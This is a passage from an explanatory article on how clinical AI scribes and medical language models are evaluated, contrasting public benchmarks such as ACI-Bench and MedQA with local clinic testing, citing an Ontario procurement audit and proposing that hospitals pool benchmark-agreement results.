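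Small tests can easily give conflicting results. In the outpatient trial, AI notes scored 37.1 out of 40 and clinicians' notes scored 34.6. UW Medicine (2026) describes a Veterans Health Administration study in which 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes on five recorded primary-care visits. Fox and colleagues report that the clinicians' notes in that study scored higher on every quality. Both studies used versions of the same rating scale, but the products, clinicians and visits differed, so each result could be right for its own setting.

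Public benchmarks are much easier to use. Anyone can run a new model on the same conversations within hours of its release, without asking patients for consent, and other researchers can check the result. Researchers can also compare dozens of models, which no clinic could afford to do with its own raters. In Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, Deborah Raji, one of Alaa's co-authors, says that not everyone needs a personalized benchmark, but that shared tests should be closer to real work than multiple-choice questions are.

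The case for local tests is that even a carefully designed public benchmark cannot capture some differences between clinics. ACI-Bench, for example, has no Groningen dialect and no link to a particular clinic's records. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) adds that no benchmark can establish by itself that its scores reflect real outcomes, so someone has to measure those outcomes while the system is in use.

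Buyers who skip independent testing may miss serious faults. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) describes an audit of how Ontario's public purchasing agency chose AI scribes. Accuracy carried little weight in the selection, which relied heavily on the vendors' own claims. Clinical and technical staff tested the 20 products and found at least one problem in each, and more than half had recorded incorrect medical information. According to the medical journal publisher JMIR, physicians objected that the audit ignored the doctor's review of each note, and one pointed out that the tests dated from 2024, but neither objection is a reason to rely on vendors' claims instead.

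*Position: Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI* recommends using benchmarks to find promising models but not to justify deploying them. A clinic following this advice would use a public benchmark to draw up a shortlist, then test those models locally. The cut-off should be low, because a strict one can exclude the best models. In Alaa and colleagues' table, a shortlist of the top three models on MedQA would have left out Llama 3 and Chimera Llama, the two best on patient cases. Dropping only the model with the lowest MedQA score would have kept both and removed Orpomed, the worst on patient cases.

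Hospitals could also pool their results. Alaa and colleagues propose that each hospital run public benchmarks alongside tests on its own records and publish only how well the two agree, so that no patient data leave the hospital. A clinic could then look for a benchmark whose rankings matched local test results at hospitals with similar patients and note-writing habits. Each hospital might test only three or four systems, but together they could provide enough comparisons to show which benchmarks predict local performance and where.
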